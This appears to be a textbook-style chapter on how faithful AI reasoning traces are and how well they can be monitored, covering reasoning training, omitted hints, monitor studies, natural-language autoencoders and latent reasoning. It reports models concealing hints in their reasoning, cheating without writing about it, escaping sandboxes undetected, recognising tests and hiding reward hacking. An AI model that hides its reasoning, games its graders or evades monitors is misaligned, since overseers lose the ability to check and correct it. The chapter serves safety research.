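OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to reason at length in this way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the model's weights.

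DeepSeek's procedure samples a group of responses to one question and gives each a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct final answer. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one response out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets a score of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. In an early version called R1-Zero, this increased accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 16 to over 70 per cent. The responses also grew much longer, and the model began to go back and check earlier steps.

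R1-Zero also mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read and the model slightly less accurate.

None of these rewards depends on whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In this respect the steps resemble hidden units, whose states the task does not specify. The steps are readable mostly because the model first learned to write from human text.

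### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies to written reasoning as well as to attention. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models chose "(A)" more often. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin's team read 426 explanations for answers that followed such misleading cues. Only one mentioned the cue, and the others gave reasons that sounded sensible.

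Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

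A model can use these hints without any intermediate steps, by picking the suggested letter. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder, so that a model had to calculate the answer from them. The models then usually wrote the calculation down. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

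Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be useful in practice. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they used a second model to look for cheating by a model that was learning to program. The second model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when they penalised the programming model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

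### Harder problems solved without written steps

If models write down the reasoning they can't do otherwise, the crucial measurement is how much they can do without writing. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published new results on monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

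凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The maximum for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

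A third test suggests how well monitoring would work without the reasoning. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which it refused to take part, which made up 64 per cent of all its test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

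### A description as a bottleneck

Researchers can also try to put into words the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lenses produce only lists of tokens, and sparse autoencoders only lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a single vector from the residual stream in several short paragraphs (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Their method uses two copies of the model under study.

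1. Run the original model on some text and record the vector $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Scale it to length 1.
2. Give the first copy, the verbalizer, a fixed prompt that asks for a description. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and $h$ replaces that token's usual vector. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which stops at the layer that $h$ came from. A learned linear formula turns its activations at the last token into an estimate, $\hat h$.
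4. Measure the error, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and use it to train both copies.

If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\hat h$ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the average error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar h$:

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

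If 0.08 is a typical error and guessing the average gives 0.32, the descriptions explain 75 per cent of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because it chooses words one at a time and a gradient can't pass through those choices. For the open-weight models, the researchers used DeepSeek's method of comparing outputs within a group. If three descriptions of the same vector lead to errors of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, the average is 0.11, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely.

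A fresh copy of the model has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these lists. With this training alone, the copies explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60 to 80 per cent.

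The preparatory stage affects how much the descriptions can prove, because their style and some of the assumptions about what they should mention come from another model's guesses. But without this stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, because the reward favours any code that the reconstructor can decode, whether or not people can read it.

To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

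### Testing the descriptions

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description, so the researchers chose five kinds of test in which they already knew something the vector should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. For all three Claude models tested, the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

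The researchers also edited descriptions to change what the model did. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed a vector from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

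Such an edit might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The edit didn't include a number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation.

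The method can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. Developers worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to describe 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

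These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In one evaluation, the written text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, probably because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a long response.

### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because the text descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

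The researchers examined five conversations in which the model switched to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

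This is strong evidence that the method is useful, because the researchers could independently find what the descriptions pointed to. Unlike a probe, the method needed neither a list of suspected languages nor labelled examples.

In another case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone.

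### Fluent and wrong

A description can contain specific false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Such errors occurred at a substantial rate and did not become rarer with training, even as the reconstructions improved. A false detail on the right subject does little harm to the reconstruction, because it may lead the reconstructor to nearly the same vector as the true one.

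Statements about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true statement usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual statements.

All these checks concern the text the model was reading, which the researchers could consult. The researchers can't directly check a statement such as "the model suspects a test". The same rules of thumb may apply to such statements, but the study doesn't establish this.

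The verbalizer can also add knowledge of its own, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw inferences that go beyond what the vector contains. Probes with a single hidden layer were already powerful enough to give misleading results in Hewitt and Liang's work, and a verbalizer is more powerful because it is an entire language model.

One of their most impressive results illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents given the descriptions could uncover the cause without searching the training data, while features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about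 the invented study. When a description named the study, the information could have come from the vector or from the verbalizer's own training. The description is useful to an auditor in either case, but it is weaker evidence about what the vector contained.

Translating activations into text also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Running simple probes on everything a model reads and writes takes much less computation.

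Several groups had worked towards the same method. Earlier researchers had trained models to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related one at about the same time as Anthropic's team. Barez and colleagues count models that interpret themselves as one of six directions in current research.

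### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The team now prioritizes research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had described its own turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

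Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as one reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Written reasoning and verbalizer descriptions have different weaknesses. A model's written reasoning can affect its later computation because it becomes part of the model's input, but it may omit any steps the model can do without writing them down. A verbalizer's description can include things the model didn't write, but it isn't fed back to the model, and some of its details are invented. Agreement between the two would be only limited evidence that they are accurate, since both come from models that learned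 what reasoning usually sounds like from similar text.

### Reasoning in activations

While an ordinary transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer's output can reach the first layer only through the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that token can carry at most 17 bits, while the final residual stream holds 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual precision of 16 bits each.

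Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the final activations from one step directly into the first layer at the next, without choosing a word. They started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning steps and gradually replaced the written steps with these activations. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems and on logic puzzles that require planning a route through a set of facts.

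| Intermediate steps | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 77% |
| Written | 43% | 78% |
| Activations | 34% | 97% |

The model did better on the puzzles with vectors than with words, perhaps because a vector can hold several possibilities at once. In one maths problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A written solution has to begin with either 3 × 60 = 180 or 3 × 3 = 9. When Hao and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its first vector, as the logit lens does, both "180" and "9" scored highly.

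A model that reasoned entirely this way would leave no intermediate text for a monitor to read or a researcher to edit. Researchers could still observe its answers and actions, and could still use probes and patching on its activations. But a verbalizer trained on ordinary text would probably need new training for vectors that no longer correspond to a single word.

The design resembles Elman's recurrent network of 1990, but Elman could compare his network's states with the grammar that had generated the sentences. Researchers studying reasoning in activations would often have no such reference, because they wouldn't know in advance which steps the model should take.
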